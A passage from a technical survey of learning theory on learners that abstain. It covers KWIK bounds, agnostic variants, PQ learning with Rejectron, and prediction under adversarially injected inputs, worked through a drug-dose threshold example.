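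*Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) shows that a learner can limit its mistakes to any fixed fraction of n, however small, while keeping the number of abstentions proportional to n. But if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than n/log n, the number of abstentions must grow faster than any polynomial in n. A learner allowed only one or two mistakes would therefore still abstain too often to be practical for large disjunctions.

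Linear classifiers also cannot be enumerated, because there are infinitely many. Sayedi and colleagues assume that every input lies at least a margin γ from the true boundary, and they estimate the vote by sampling random classifiers from the version space. A learner allowed k mistakes in d dimensions needs on the order of R^(1/k) × log R abstentions, where R = (1 + √d/γ)^d. For three mistakes, three dimensions and a margin of 0.1, this is about 160 abstentions, ignoring constants.

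Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison bring this kind of hybrid back to reinforcement learning in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*. They combine the KWIK and mistake-bound models for agents that learn both from a teacher's demonstrations and from their own exploration.

### The exact number of abstentions

Li and colleagues asked whether some dimension of a hypothesis class could determine its KWIK bound, as the Littlestone dimension determines the number of mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) found one for noise-free classification in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. Their dimension, ELdim(H, k), is the smallest total of mistakes and abstentions that a deterministic learner can guarantee if it may make at most k mistakes. It equals the KWIK bound when k = 0 and the Littlestone dimension when k is at least that dimension.

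When the remaining hypotheses disagree on an input, the optimal learner compares answering 1, answering 0 and abstaining. A wrong answer eliminates the hypotheses that agreed with it and uses up one permitted mistake. An abstention uses up no permitted mistakes, but the adversary can then keep either the hypotheses that predict 1 or those that predict 0. For each response, the learner calculates how many further mistakes and abstentions the adversary could force, and it chooses the response with the smallest worst case.

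Suppose the learner may make one mistake on the nine thresholds. On input 1 it answers 0, because a mistake would leave only h_1 and end the search. On input 4 the thresholds split four to five. If the learner answers 0 and is wrong, four thresholds remain and it may make no more mistakes, so the adversary can force three abstentions. If it abstains, at most five thresholds remain and it may still make one mistake, so the adversary can force only two more mistakes or abstentions. The learner therefore abstains, and its worst-case total of mistakes and abstentions is three.

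For N thresholds, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that ELdim(H, k) is the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ N,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. This gives the following totals:

| Mistakes permitted | Nine thresholds | 1,000 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 999 |
| 1 | 3 | 44 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

The first permitted mistake reduces the total far more than all the later ones together. With nine thresholds, it already brings the total down to the Littlestone dimension, so permitting more mistakes reduces it no further. The same formula is an upper bound for every class of N hypotheses, so no class of a given size is harder than thresholds.

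Infinite classes can behave differently, even if their Littlestone dimension is finite. One example is the class of all rules that answer 1 everywhere except on at most l of infinitely many inputs. A learner that may make l mistakes never has to abstain, because it can answer 1 on every new input and remember the exceptions. If it may make only l − 1 mistakes, no finite number of abstentions is enough. All of these results assume that some hypothesis in the class is correct. One of the simplest ways for that assumption to fail is for the truth to be a good rule with a few unpredictable exceptions.

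## KWIK learners when no hypothesis is exactly right

A KWIK learner gives an answer when all the remaining hypotheses agree on it. Their agreement guarantees that the answer is right only if one of them is correct. If none is, they can agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give it instead of abstaining.

### How enumeration fails

In the eight-point example, the true label is again 1 only on doses 4, 5 and 6. The learner uses the enumeration algorithm and receives a label only when it abstains.

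Suppose dose 8 comes first. The thresholds h_1 to h_8 output 1 and h_9 outputs 0, so the learner abstains and receives the label 0, which eliminates every hypothesis except h_9. From then on the learner outputs 0 on every input without abstaining, and is wrong on all three good doses.

Now suppose dose 4 comes first. The learner abstains, sees the label 1 and keeps h_1 to h_4. These four agree that doses 5 to 8 are safe and effective, so the learner approves doses 7 and 8 without abstaining and never sees the labels that would reveal its mistake.

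Every other order leads to one of these two outcomes, depending on which of the doses 4 to 8 comes first. With uniformly random inputs, that dose has a 60% chance of being good. If it is good, the learner settles on h_4 and is wrong on a quarter of all inputs. Otherwise it settles on h_9 and is wrong on three eighths. In both cases it abstains at most six times.

The halving algorithm sees every label and ends up with an empty version space here, which proves that no threshold is correct. Li and colleagues include a check for an empty version space in the enumeration algorithm, but with two possible labels the check never finds one. The learner sees a label only when it abstains, and it abstains only when each label is predicted by at least one remaining hypothesis, so some hypothesis always survives. The check can work for numerical outputs. In the earlier example of the union algorithm,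 the two remaining functions predicted 3 and 5/3, so an observed output of 2 would have eliminated both.

The learner could also audit itself by asking for the label on a random 1% of the inputs it would otherwise answer. But it would approve an average of 99 toxic doses before an audit caught one. It would also send about 10,000 queries in a million rounds, and the number of queries would keep growing with T, which the KWIK model does not allow.

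In the original definition, Li and colleagues require the bound on abstentions to hold even if the truth lies outside the class, but they drop the accuracy requirement in that case. Enumeration satisfies this definition because each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, whether or not any is correct. So when none is correct, the learner still asks few questions, but its answers can be wrong any number of times.

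No learner can guarantee both accurate predictions and a bounded number of abstentions without some other assumption. If a coin toss fixes the label of each of infinitely many inputs, a learner that must never err has to abstain on every input it hasn't seen before. A weaker guarantee therefore needs some limit on how far the true labels depart from the hypothesis class. Researchers have tried limiting the size of the best hypothesis's errors and limiting their number.

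### Hypotheses that are slightly wrong everywhere

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the definition of KWIK learning to allow the best hypothesis to have a nonzero approximation error. They are motivated by reinforcement learning, where an agent often plans with a learned model that may not represent its environment exactly. They show that an efficient model learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm under this relaxed definition, but they also find that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

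For a finite class H without noise, a short argument shows how a learner can tolerate approximation errors. Suppose some hypothesis f* is within D of the true output on every input. Whenever the learner abstains, it discards all hypotheses that are more than D away from the output it observes, so f* always survives. On a new input, it compares the highest and lowest predictions of the remaining hypotheses:

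- If they differ by at most 2(D + ε), the learner answers with the midpoint. This is within D + ε of the prediction of f*, which is itself within D of the truth, so the answer is off by at most 2D + ε.
- If they differ by more, the learner abstains. No output can be within D of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so the observed output removes at least one hypothesis.

The learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as in the realizable case, but its answers can be off by up to 2D + ε instead of ε. With D = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, for example, an answer can be off by 0.21.

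Linear functions are much harder. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that, under Szita and Szepesvári's definition, the number of labels may be exponential in the number of variables, d.

Inputs that are nearly perpendicular to each other show how this happens. In d dimensions, there are at least e^(d/64) unit vectors such that the dot product of any two lies between −1/4 and 1/4. If w is 4D times one of these vectors, the linear function w·x equals 4D on that vector and lies between −D and D on the others. The true output can therefore be 4D on that vector and 0 on the others, and still be within D of a linear function on all of them. The same holds with −4D in place of 4D.

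Suppose the adversary presents the vectors one at a time and every output so far has been 0. The next output could still be 4D or −4D, and any answer would be off by at least 4D in one of the two cases. A learner that has to be within 2D + ε, with ε below 2D, must therefore abstain on every vector. With 1,000 variables, that means more than six million abstentions, compared with 1,000 when a linear function is exactly right. The learner is again searching for a single exception, and an error of at most D on each of the other inputs is enough to hide it.

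This construction weakens quickly as the accuracy requirement loosens. If answers may be off by about 10D, the construction yields only about a dozen vectors for 1,000 variables.

A guarantee that tolerates small errors does not help when labels are 0 or 1. A threshold that is wrong on even one input is off by 1 there, so D is 1, and every possible answer is within 2D + ε of the truth. This applies to the threshold h_4, which is right on six doses and wrong on two. The guarantee suits a model that is slightly wrong everywhere, such as a robot's model of its own motion that leaves out a little friction.

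A later approach to reinforcement learning drops the requirement that each prediction be accurate. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that any no-regret algorithm can be used to find a near-optimal policy, even if the real system is not in the class of models. The result requires that some model have low training error and that the learner have a good exploration distribution, meaning a suitable range of situations to learn from. The guarantee covers the policy's overall performance, so it does not rule out a disastrous individual step.

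### Hypotheses with a few exceptions

Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that some hypothesis in the class is wrong on at most l inputs, instead of limiting the size of its errors. In the drug example, l is 2 because h_4 is wrong only on doses 7 and 8. Each such input counts once, however often it comes up. As in the work of Sayedi and colleagues, the learner sees the label after every round and may make at most k mistakes.

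One solution is to enlarge the class by adding every rule that differs from one of the original hypotheses on at most l inputs. The enlarged class then contains the truth, so the optimal algorithm for the realizable case still works.

For example, suppose the learner knows that l is 2, may make no mistakes, and sees the doses 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 in that order. It abstains on all six. The only explanation left is then h_4 with exceptions at 7 and 8, so the learner can answer correctly on doses 1 and 2 without having seen them. It never approves a toxic dose, but it abstains only two fewer times than a learner that memorises all eight labels.

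The learner also has to know l, or at least an upper bound on it. Suppose it assumes that there is at most one exception and sees doses 8, 7 and 4 in that order. It abstains each time, and the only explanation left is h_9 with an exception at dose 4. It then confidently but wrongly rejects dose 5. The learner can therefore still make confident errors when no hypothesis in the enlarged class is exactly right.

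Even a correct l may not help if the learner is allowed only k mistakes, with k < l. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove this with a class that contains only the rule "always 1", on infinitely many possible inputs. The adversary presents a new input in every round. If the learner answers 1, the label is 0, which uses up one exception. If it answers 0 or abstains, the label is 1. Every answer is therefore wrong, and after k mistakes the learner must abstain on every new input, because at least one exception is still left. Any class on infinitely many inputs has the same problem, since the adversary needs only one hypothesis to deviate from. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove the same result for a learner that randomises between answering 0, answering 1 and abstaining, if k limits its expected number of mistakes.

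If k is at least l, a finite number of abstentions is enough. For N hypotheses, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that the total of mistakes and abstentions is at most

e(k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1 − l)),

where e is about 2.718. Without exceptions, the exponent in the bound of Sayedi and colleagues was 1/(k + 1). The first l permitted mistakes now only make up for the exceptions, and only further ones reduce the number of abstentions.

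The proof also contains a tighter bound, the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ N × (C(t, 0) + … + C(t, l)).

For 1,000 thresholds on the real line, this gives the following limits on the total of mistakes and abstentions:

| Mistakes permitted | No exceptions | Up to two exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | no limit |
| 1 | 44 | no limit |
| 2 | 18 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 110 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
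| 5 | 10 | 26 |

A learner that is allowed as many mistakes as there are exceptions needs up to about (l + 1) × N abstentions. In the example, allowing one more mistake reduces this from 3,000 to about 110.

Infinite classes can require even more mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri give a class of Littlestone dimension d for which no finite number of abstentions is enough unless the learner may make at least l + d mistakes. Each rule in that class answers 1 except on at most d inputs, so with l further exceptions the truth can differ from "always 1" on l + d inputs. For any class of Littlestone dimension d and any k of at least l + d, they prove that the total of mistakes and abstentions is at most

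(k + 1) × e^((2k + 2)/(k + 1 − l − d)).

With d = 3 and l = 2, this is about 980,000 if the learner is allowed five mistakes and about 430 if it is allowed ten.

The same results apply to a learner that receives advice from N experts, the best of whom is wrong in at most l rounds. Zhang and Chaudhuri add the round number to each input. This makes all inputs distinct, so each of the best expert's errors counts as a separate exception.

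These guarantees are useful only if exceptions are rare. If new inputs keep arriving and the best hypothesis is wrong on a quarter of them, l is about 250,000 after a million rounds. If the learner is allowed only 249,999 mistakes, an adversary can make every answer it gives wrong, so that it abstains on the other 750,001 rounds. To avoid this, the learner must be allowed as many mistakes as the best hypothesis makes. Regret bounds for learners that always answer also include that number of mistakes.

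### What alignment researchers wanted from KWIK

Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted guarantees that an AI system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they named KWIK as a precedent. They considered conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the correct one in, say, 95% of cases, too weak because a single error could be very harmful.

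They call the problem "inductive ambiguity identification". A system should notice when its training data do not determine the right answer, and ask. They illustrate it with a parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The pictures of Soviet tanks all came from a sunny day and those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his laboratory. A classifier seemed to recognise different kinds of bugs on microscope slides, but it was using the size of the bubbles, which differed because the slides came from different days.

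A KWIK learner would handle the tanks well if one of its hypotheses classified them by type and another by brightness. On a bright picture of an American tank, the two would disagree and the learner would request help. But if all its hypotheses classified by brightness, they would all predict that the tank was Soviet, just as h_1 to h_4 agree on dose 7, and the learner would answer with confidence. Taylor and colleagues want a system that detects when none of its hypotheses fits a pattern in the world and flags the predictions this might affect.

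They saw two obstacles to using KWIK for this purpose. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions with few variables. The guarantees also required a correct hypothesis. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same research agenda, MIRI explained that this assumption is unrealistic because a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, so the actual universe will not be one of them.

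The talk also described a Bayesian alternative, in which the system has a prior Q over all possible ways to label the inputs. Q is wrong, but there is some unknown better prior P, and the system should do almost as well as if it knew P. This requires what MIRI calls a grain of truth, meaning that for some number M and every labelling f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/M.

Any event is then at most M times as likely under P as under Q. If M is 1,000, a system can keep the probability of a disaster under P below one in a million by acting only when the probability under Q is below one in a billion. MIRI reported early results suggesting that a system could perform well while avoiding catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases, including online supervised learning, but the work was unfinished.

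Requiring a grain of truth still rules out priors that exclude the truth. In the drug example, a prior over the nine thresholds gives the true labelling probability zero, so no M is large enough. If the prior instead puts half its weight on the thresholds and spreads the other half evenly over all 256 labellings, the true one has probability 1/512, and M = 512 is enough even if P gives it probability 1. This prior covers every possible labelling, but the required M doubles with each additional input, reaching about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 100 inputs.

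## Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A KWIK learner may abstain only a limited number of times even if an adversary chooses every input, and under that rule even intervals on a line are too hard to learn. In many applications the rule is stricter than it needs to be. It is reasonable for a doctor to refer a patient with symptoms that nobody in the practice has seen before, but not to refer every common cold. Several recent models therefore count an abstention against the learner only if the input came from the same distribution as most of the data, and they allow unlimited abstentions on unfamiliar inputs.

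### Test inputs from anywhere

The simplest version has two batches of data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the learner n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from another distribution Q, which can be anything. Lung scans from before 2019 show no signs of COVID-19, for example, and spammers keep inventing images that a filter has never met. A single hypothesis in the class gives the correct label for both batches. The learner outputs a classifier that may reject inputs, which is another word for abstaining. With probability at least 1 − δ, this classifier must satisfy

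(share of P rejected) + (share of Q answered wrongly) ≤ ε.

This is called PQ learning. It limits rejections on P, even though the test inputs come from Q, because no general limit on rejections under Q is possible. If P and Q have nothing in common, rejecting the whole test set may be the only safe choice. The limit on P carries over to Q to the extent that the two distributions overlap. The share of Q rejected is at most the share of P rejected plus the total variation distance, which is the share of inputs one would have to change to turn P into Q. If that distance is 20% and the learner rejects 1% of P, it rejects at most 21% of Q.

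The learner has to see the test inputs before it decides what to reject. Suppose the true label is 1 inside some interval on a line and 0 outside it, and every training example has the label 0. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. A learner that rejects every gap also rejects nearly all new inputs from P. A learner that answers 0 everywhere is wrong on the whole test set if all of Q lies inside the true interval. If the learner can see the test inputs, it can reject only the gaps that contain more than k of them and answer 0 elsewhere. It then makes at most k errors, because the true interval fits into a single gap.

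### Searching for rivals

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, generalises this idea. It starts with any hypothesis h that fits all the training labels. It then looks for a second hypothesis that agrees with h on every training input but differs from h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two differ and repeats the search on the remaining test inputs until no such hypothesis exists.

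For example, suppose h_4 is correct, ε is 1%, and the training data contain every dose except 4 and 5. The thresholds h_4, h_5 and h_6 all fit, and the learner chooses h_5. If 30% of the test patients receive dose 4, the only dose on which h_4 and h_5 differ, then h_4 counts as a rival because 30% exceeds ε. The learner rejects dose 4, on which h_5 is wrong. If only 0.5% of the test patients receive dose 5, h_6 does not count as a rival, and the learner still answers on dose 5.

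The guarantee holds because the true classifier is a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs still accepted, the true classifier would differ from h on those inputs and the search would continue. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The learner never rejects a training input, so it also rarely rejects a new input from P. For a class of VC dimension d, the bound on the share of P rejected grows like d/(nε), up to logarithmic factors, so a smaller ε allows more rejections. Balancing the error and rejection bounds gives a rate of order √(d/n) for both.

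With d = 1 and 100,000 inputs in each batch, each rate is at most 1.9%, with 95% confidence. This holds even if an adversary inspects h and then replaces any number of the test inputs, though the rejection rate then refers to the original inputs. When P and Q are the same, an ordinary learner's error shrinks much faster, on the order of d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that √(d/n) is the best possible for some classes when P and Q differ. Reducing both rates tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as much data.

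They also tested the approach on handwriting, with classifiers trained on eight lower-case letters. For one test set, an adversary found a misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, misclassified all the copies. Its error rate was only 0.8% on a second test set, which had capital letters mixed in. A simplified relative of Rejectron learns to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejects those that clearly belong to the test set. It kept both errors and rejections of ordinary letters low on both test sets.

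Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using such a method to make up for unrepresentative data, and recommend collecting more varied data instead. Commercial programs that infer gender from photographs make many errors on dark-skinned faces, probably because their developers trained them mostly on light-skinned ones. Rejecting dark-skinned faces as unfamiliar could also do harm.

### What arbitrary labels do to PQ learning

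Rejectron still works with random label noise if each label's probability of being wrong is below a fixed limit that is itself less than one half. It then needs on the order of n² additional labelled examples.

The problem is harder when labels are arbitrary. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that some hypothesis has an error rate of at most η on both P and Q, and that the learner knows η. Even then, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on Q and its rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8). If η is 0.01%, this limit is 0.35%, which is 35 times η. Rejectron achieves rates of order √η, close to this limit.

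The condition on Q is also hard to meet. In the drug example, where only doses 4, 5 and 6 are good, suppose the training patients received doses 1 to 6 equally often and all the test patients receive dose 8. The only threshold that fits the training labels is h_4, so Rejectron finds no rival and approves the toxic dose every time. The agnostic version gives less weight to disagreements on training inputs, which can make h_9 a rival. But h_9 differs from h_4 on doses 4, 5 and 6, so the learner would then reject half the ordinary inputs as well. The smallest possible η here is 50%, because h_4 is wrong on every test input and h_9 is wrong on half the training inputs.

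### Why PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning

To find rivals, Rejectron needs a method that minimises errors on arbitrarily labelled data, which is computationally intractable for many classes. Kalai and Kanade show that a reliable learner, which has to avoid only one kind of error, is enough. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains an ordinary classifier c on the examples from P, then splits the inputs by whether c outputs 0 or 1.

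In the first slice, the algorithm must guard against test inputs whose true label is 1. It mixes the slice's training inputs, which keep their true labels, with the slice's test inputs, which all get the artificial label 1. It runs a positive-reliable learner on the mixture and rejects every input in the slice that the resulting rule labels 1. It repeats this with the remaining test inputs until few remain or the rule labels hardly any of them 1. For ε = 0.1, this takes at most 46 rounds. The algorithm does the same in the second slice with the labels swapped.

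The true hypothesis produces no false positives on the mixture, because it is right on the training inputs and all the test inputs have the label 1. A positive-reliable learner must therefore label about as many test inputs 1 as the true hypothesis does. As long as many dangerous inputs remain, the learner finds a rule that removes a substantial share of the test inputs. Because this rule produces almost no false positives, it rejects hardly any ordinary inputs.

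Without the slicing, the method can fail. Suppose each hypothesis divides the plane by a line through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test set also contains v and −v. The learner cannot infer the label of v from the labels of u and −u, so it must reject v and −v. But every line through the origin separates v from −v, so no hypothesis can pick out both.

The reverse reduction shows how a guarantee that assumes a correct hypothesis can yield one that doesn't need that assumption. Suppose a learner needs a rule with almost no false positives, but no hypothesis fits the labels. It gives a PQ learner its negative examples as the training set and its positive examples, without labels, as the test set. The best hypothesis without false positives answers 0 on every negative example, so it can serve as the correct hypothesis. The PQ learner never receives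 the labels that would contradict it. The final rule answers 0 where the PQ learner answers 0, and 1 where it answers 1 or rejects.

The PQ learner rejects few of the negative examples, so few of them become false positives. The learner also mixes some negative examples into the test set to make wrong answers on them rare. On the positive examples, the PQ learner rarely contradicts the best hypothesis, so the final rule misses few that this hypothesis classifies correctly. In the drug example, the training set consists of doses 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, all labeled 0. Only h_9 fits, so the PQ learner also answers 0 on doses 4, 5 and 6, and the final rule again approves nothing.

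The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors in running time. Montasser cites a recent proof that a coarser model, in which the learner must accept or reject the whole test set, is equivalent to both.

### Injected inputs in a stream

PQ learning requires the whole test set in advance. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the mixed model that Montasser later used. In this model, inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary can inject its own among the random ones as often as it likes. The learner is never told which inputs were injected. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only on the random inputs, where they are called wrongful abstentions. For now, we again assume that some hypothesis in the class is correct on all inputs.

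One application is in computer processors, which can predict which way a program will branch and start work early, or wait until the branch is resolved. A wrong prediction wastes work. Waiting is no slower than never predicting, but on ordinary programs it gives up the speed that prediction is meant to gain.

Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 show how much this model helps. Against a full adversary, a learner that must answer can make a mistake in every round, and a KWIK learner can have to abstain in every round. Here, a learner that follows the usual cautious rule of answering only where the whole version space agrees makes no mistakes. It abstains only between the largest input labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1 seen so far. The nth random input can land in this zone only if it is the closest to the true threshold on its side among the first n random inputs. At most two of these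 inputs meet that condition, and all orders are equally likely, so the probability is at most 2/n. Injected inputs can only shrink the zone. Over a million rounds, the expected number of wrongful abstentions is therefore at most about 28, however many inputs the adversary injects.

For richer classes, this rule abstains too often. If the truth may consist of two intervals and random inputs almost never fall into the second, the learner has to abstain nearly everywhere in case the next input is in that second interval. For this class, Goel and colleagues suggest that the learner answer when the nearest labelled inputs on both sides have the same label, and abstain otherwise. The learner will sometimes be wrong, but each mistake reveals a new interval or gap, so it can make only a few.

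### Measuring what a mistake would teach

To extend this to any class of VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues measure how much the learner still has to learn. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that the version space V shatters k fresh random inputs. For k = 1, this is the probability that an input falls in the disagreement region. Their learner starts with k = d. It calculates what ρ_k would become if the current input were labeled 0 and if it were labeled 1, and abstains if both values are close to the current ρ_k. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the larger value, so a mistake reduces ρ_k considerably. Once ρ_k is very small, the learner moves on to k − 1. With a known distribution, it makes at most d² log T mistakes and 6d wrongful abstentions on average.

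Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow only in proportion to d. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved this by combining all the levels in one weighted shattering potential:

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ_1(V) + β²ρ_2(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V).

The learner calculates Θ for each possible label of the current input. It abstains if both values exceed three quarters of the current value of Θ. Otherwise, it answers with the label that has the higher value.

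The class in which each hypothesis labels exactly one input 1 forced a KWIK learner to abstain over a million times on 20-bit strings. The hypotheses disagree about every new input, but a label of 1 would leave only one hypothesis and reduce Θ to 1, while a label of 0 would hardly change Θ. A learner that uses Θ therefore answers 0 and makes at most one mistake.

In the drug example, suppose the learner knows that the truth is an interval, and dose 6 comes first. Initially, the intervals shatter all 28 pairs of doses. If dose 6 is good, the remaining intervals shatter only the 10 pairs with one dose on either side of it. If dose 6 is bad, they shatter only the 11 pairs with both doses on the same side of it. When β is large, the pairs dominate Θ, so the learner answers 0. This is wrong because dose 6 is good, but only 10 of the 28 pairs are left.

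The bound on mistakes follows from the way Θ shrinks. It starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, falls by at least a quarter with each mistake, and never drops below 1 while the truth is in the version space. The learner therefore makes at most

d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

mistakes.

To bound the number of wrongful abstentions, suppose k random inputs remain shattered whichever label the current input x has. The version space must then shatter x together with those k inputs, so the values of Θ for the two labels add up to at most the current Θ plus an extra term for these larger sets. If x is itself random, a larger set consists of k + 1 random inputs, so the average extra term for each k is β^k ρ_(k+1). Θ already contains ρ_(k+1) with weight β^(k+1), so the extra terms together average at most Θ/β. The learner abstains only if the two values add up to more than 1.5 Θ, which requires the extra terms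 to total more than Θ/2. By Markov's inequality, this has probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of wrongful abstentions in T rounds is at most 2T/β.

Setting β = T gives O(d log T) mistakes and at most two wrongful abstentions on average. Over a million rounds, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes per unit of VC dimension, even if the adversary reacts to everything the learner does.

### When the distribution is unknown

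These learners need exact probabilities under the distribution of ordinary inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that estimating them in the obvious way would take T^O(d) samples. The learner also has no clean samples, only a history that the adversary may have contaminated. One natural way to estimate uncertainty is to remove each past example in turn and check whether the others determine its label. If the adversary injects a thousand copies of one input, the remaining copies always determine the label of the one removed, so the estimated uncertainty falls towards zero even though the learner knows no more than before.

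Blanchard and colleagues count every set of past inputs that the class can label in any way while matching the observed labels on all other past inputs. A set of k inputs has weight β^k, where β is now well below 1. The learner applies the three-quarters rule to the total weight, which need not be an accurate estimate of anything. A new example raises the total by a factor of at most 1 + β, and a mistake lowers it by at least a quarter. Since the total never falls below 1, the share of rounds with mistakes is at most of order β.

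The order of the examples does not affect this total. In any history, there are only about 2d/β examples on which the learner would abstain if they came last. The random inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the learner abstains on the ith of them with probability at most on the order of d/(βi). Summing over all rounds gives d/β times a logarithm, and a variant that gives more weight to older examples removes the logarithm. With β = T^(α−1), the learner makes O(T^α) mistakes and O(dT^(1−α)) wrongful abstentions on average, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. The bound on abstentions requires the adversary to fix its injections in advance. If the adversary can react, Blanchard and colleagues have similar bounds only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

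With d = 1, α = 1/2 and a million rounds, this is about 1,000 of each, ignoring constants, compared with 48 and two when the distribution is known. Edelman and Goel had proved in February 2026 that some such gap is unavoidable. Their construction uses a tree in which, for a million rounds, every node has about 1,000 children. Each hypothesis is a path down from the root and labels the nodes on that path 1 and all others 0. This class has VC dimension 1. The rounds are split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs are random children of the latest node on the true path, and one of these children continues the path.

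One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary injects all the others. The learner cannot tell the blocks apart. Until it has seen the child that continues the path, answering 0 is wrong about once in 1,000 rounds. Abstaining is wrongful if the round belongs to the ordinary block, and the chance of that is also one in 1,000. The expected total of mistakes and wrongful abstentions is therefore of order 1,000 whatever the learner does. Blanchard and colleagues extend this argument to a lower bound that matches their result for every α and every VC dimension. The bound applies to the hardest classes, but thresholds still need only about 28 abstentions.

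When the distribution is unknown, Goel and colleagues proved bounds of order √T in 2023, up to logarithmic factors, but only for axis-aligned rectangles and classes of VC dimension 1. Earlier in 2026, Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, with about T^(3/4) errors of each kind, or 32,000 in a million rounds. Edelman and Goel lowered this to T^(2/3), or 10,000, for linear classifiers in the plane.

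### Brackets

All of these learners rely on the true hypothesis staying in the version space. Montasser drops this assumption and lets the adversary choose every label, for both random and injected inputs. The learner then has to compete with the best hypothesis in the class.

Even if the learner knew the distribution and picked a finite list of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is close to one on the list, a weighted vote over the list would fail. Goel and colleagues explain that two hypotheses that agree on almost all ordinary inputs can still differ on others, and the adversary can inject exactly those inputs.

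Brackets solve this problem. A bracket is a pair of rules, a lower and an upper one, where the upper rule answers 1 wherever the lower one does. It contains every hypothesis between the two. Each bracket defines an expert that gives the shared answer where both rules agree and abstains where they differ. For example, h_5 and h_3 form a bracket that contains h_3, h_4 and h_5. Its expert answers 0 on inputs 1 and 2, answers 1 on 5 to 8, and abstains on 3 and 4. Whenever an expert answers, even on an injected input, it agrees with every hypothesis in its bracket, so it never makes a mistake that one of those hypotheses avoids.

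The bracketing number N is the number of brackets needed so that every hypothesis lies in one whose expert abstains on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. For thresholds on a line, N is about 1/ε. With a known distribution, the learner runs the ordinary weighted vote, also called multiplicative weights, over these experts and follows one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The regret is again at most √(½ T ln N). Abstentions do not reduce an expert's weight, and they don't need to, because every expert rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. For thresholds with a million rounds and ε = 1/T, the regret is at most about 2,600, and the learner wrongly abstains at most once on average.

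### Building brackets from a contaminated history

When the distribution is unknown, the learner divides the rounds into blocks of length τ and abstains throughout the first block. At the start of each later block, it builds new brackets from all the inputs seen so far, requiring the two rules in each bracket to agree on every one of those inputs. It then resets the weights and runs the same method until the block ends.

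The learner does not need to know which past inputs were random. If the two rules agree on the whole history, they also agree on the m random inputs in it. When the rules come from a class of finite VC dimension d_B, they therefore differ on a new random input with probability at most of order d_B log(T)/m. Injected inputs only add points on which the rules must agree. An earlier method by Yu and Blanchard effectively guesses which inputs were random and runs a separate learner for each guess. Montasser notes that this method would multiply the errors of the best hypothesis by a large factor. Even doubling a 25% error rate would give 50%, the same as random guessing between two labels.

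Each block adds at most √(½ τ ln N) to the regret, and there are about T/τ blocks. Short blocks therefore mean more regret. Long blocks mean more wrongful abstentions, since the learner may abstain on up to 2τ random inputs before it has collected enough of them. With τ = T^(1−α), Montasser proves these bounds, up to constant factors:

- The expected number of mistakes minus those of the best hypothesis is at most √(T^(1+α) log N).
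- The expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most T^(1−α) + d_B log² T.

If some hypothesis is correct, the first bound improves to T^α log N. All of this holds even if the adversary reacts to the learner. For a million rounds, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class, the bounds compare as follows:

| α | Block length | Excess mistakes, arbitrary labels | Mistakes, correct hypothesis | Wrongful abstentions |
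|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2/3 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The best balance is therefore about 10,000 of each when no hypothesis is correct and about 1,000 of each when one is. The logarithms are not negligible, since for thresholds and α = 1/3 the proven bound on the excess mistakes is about 27,000.

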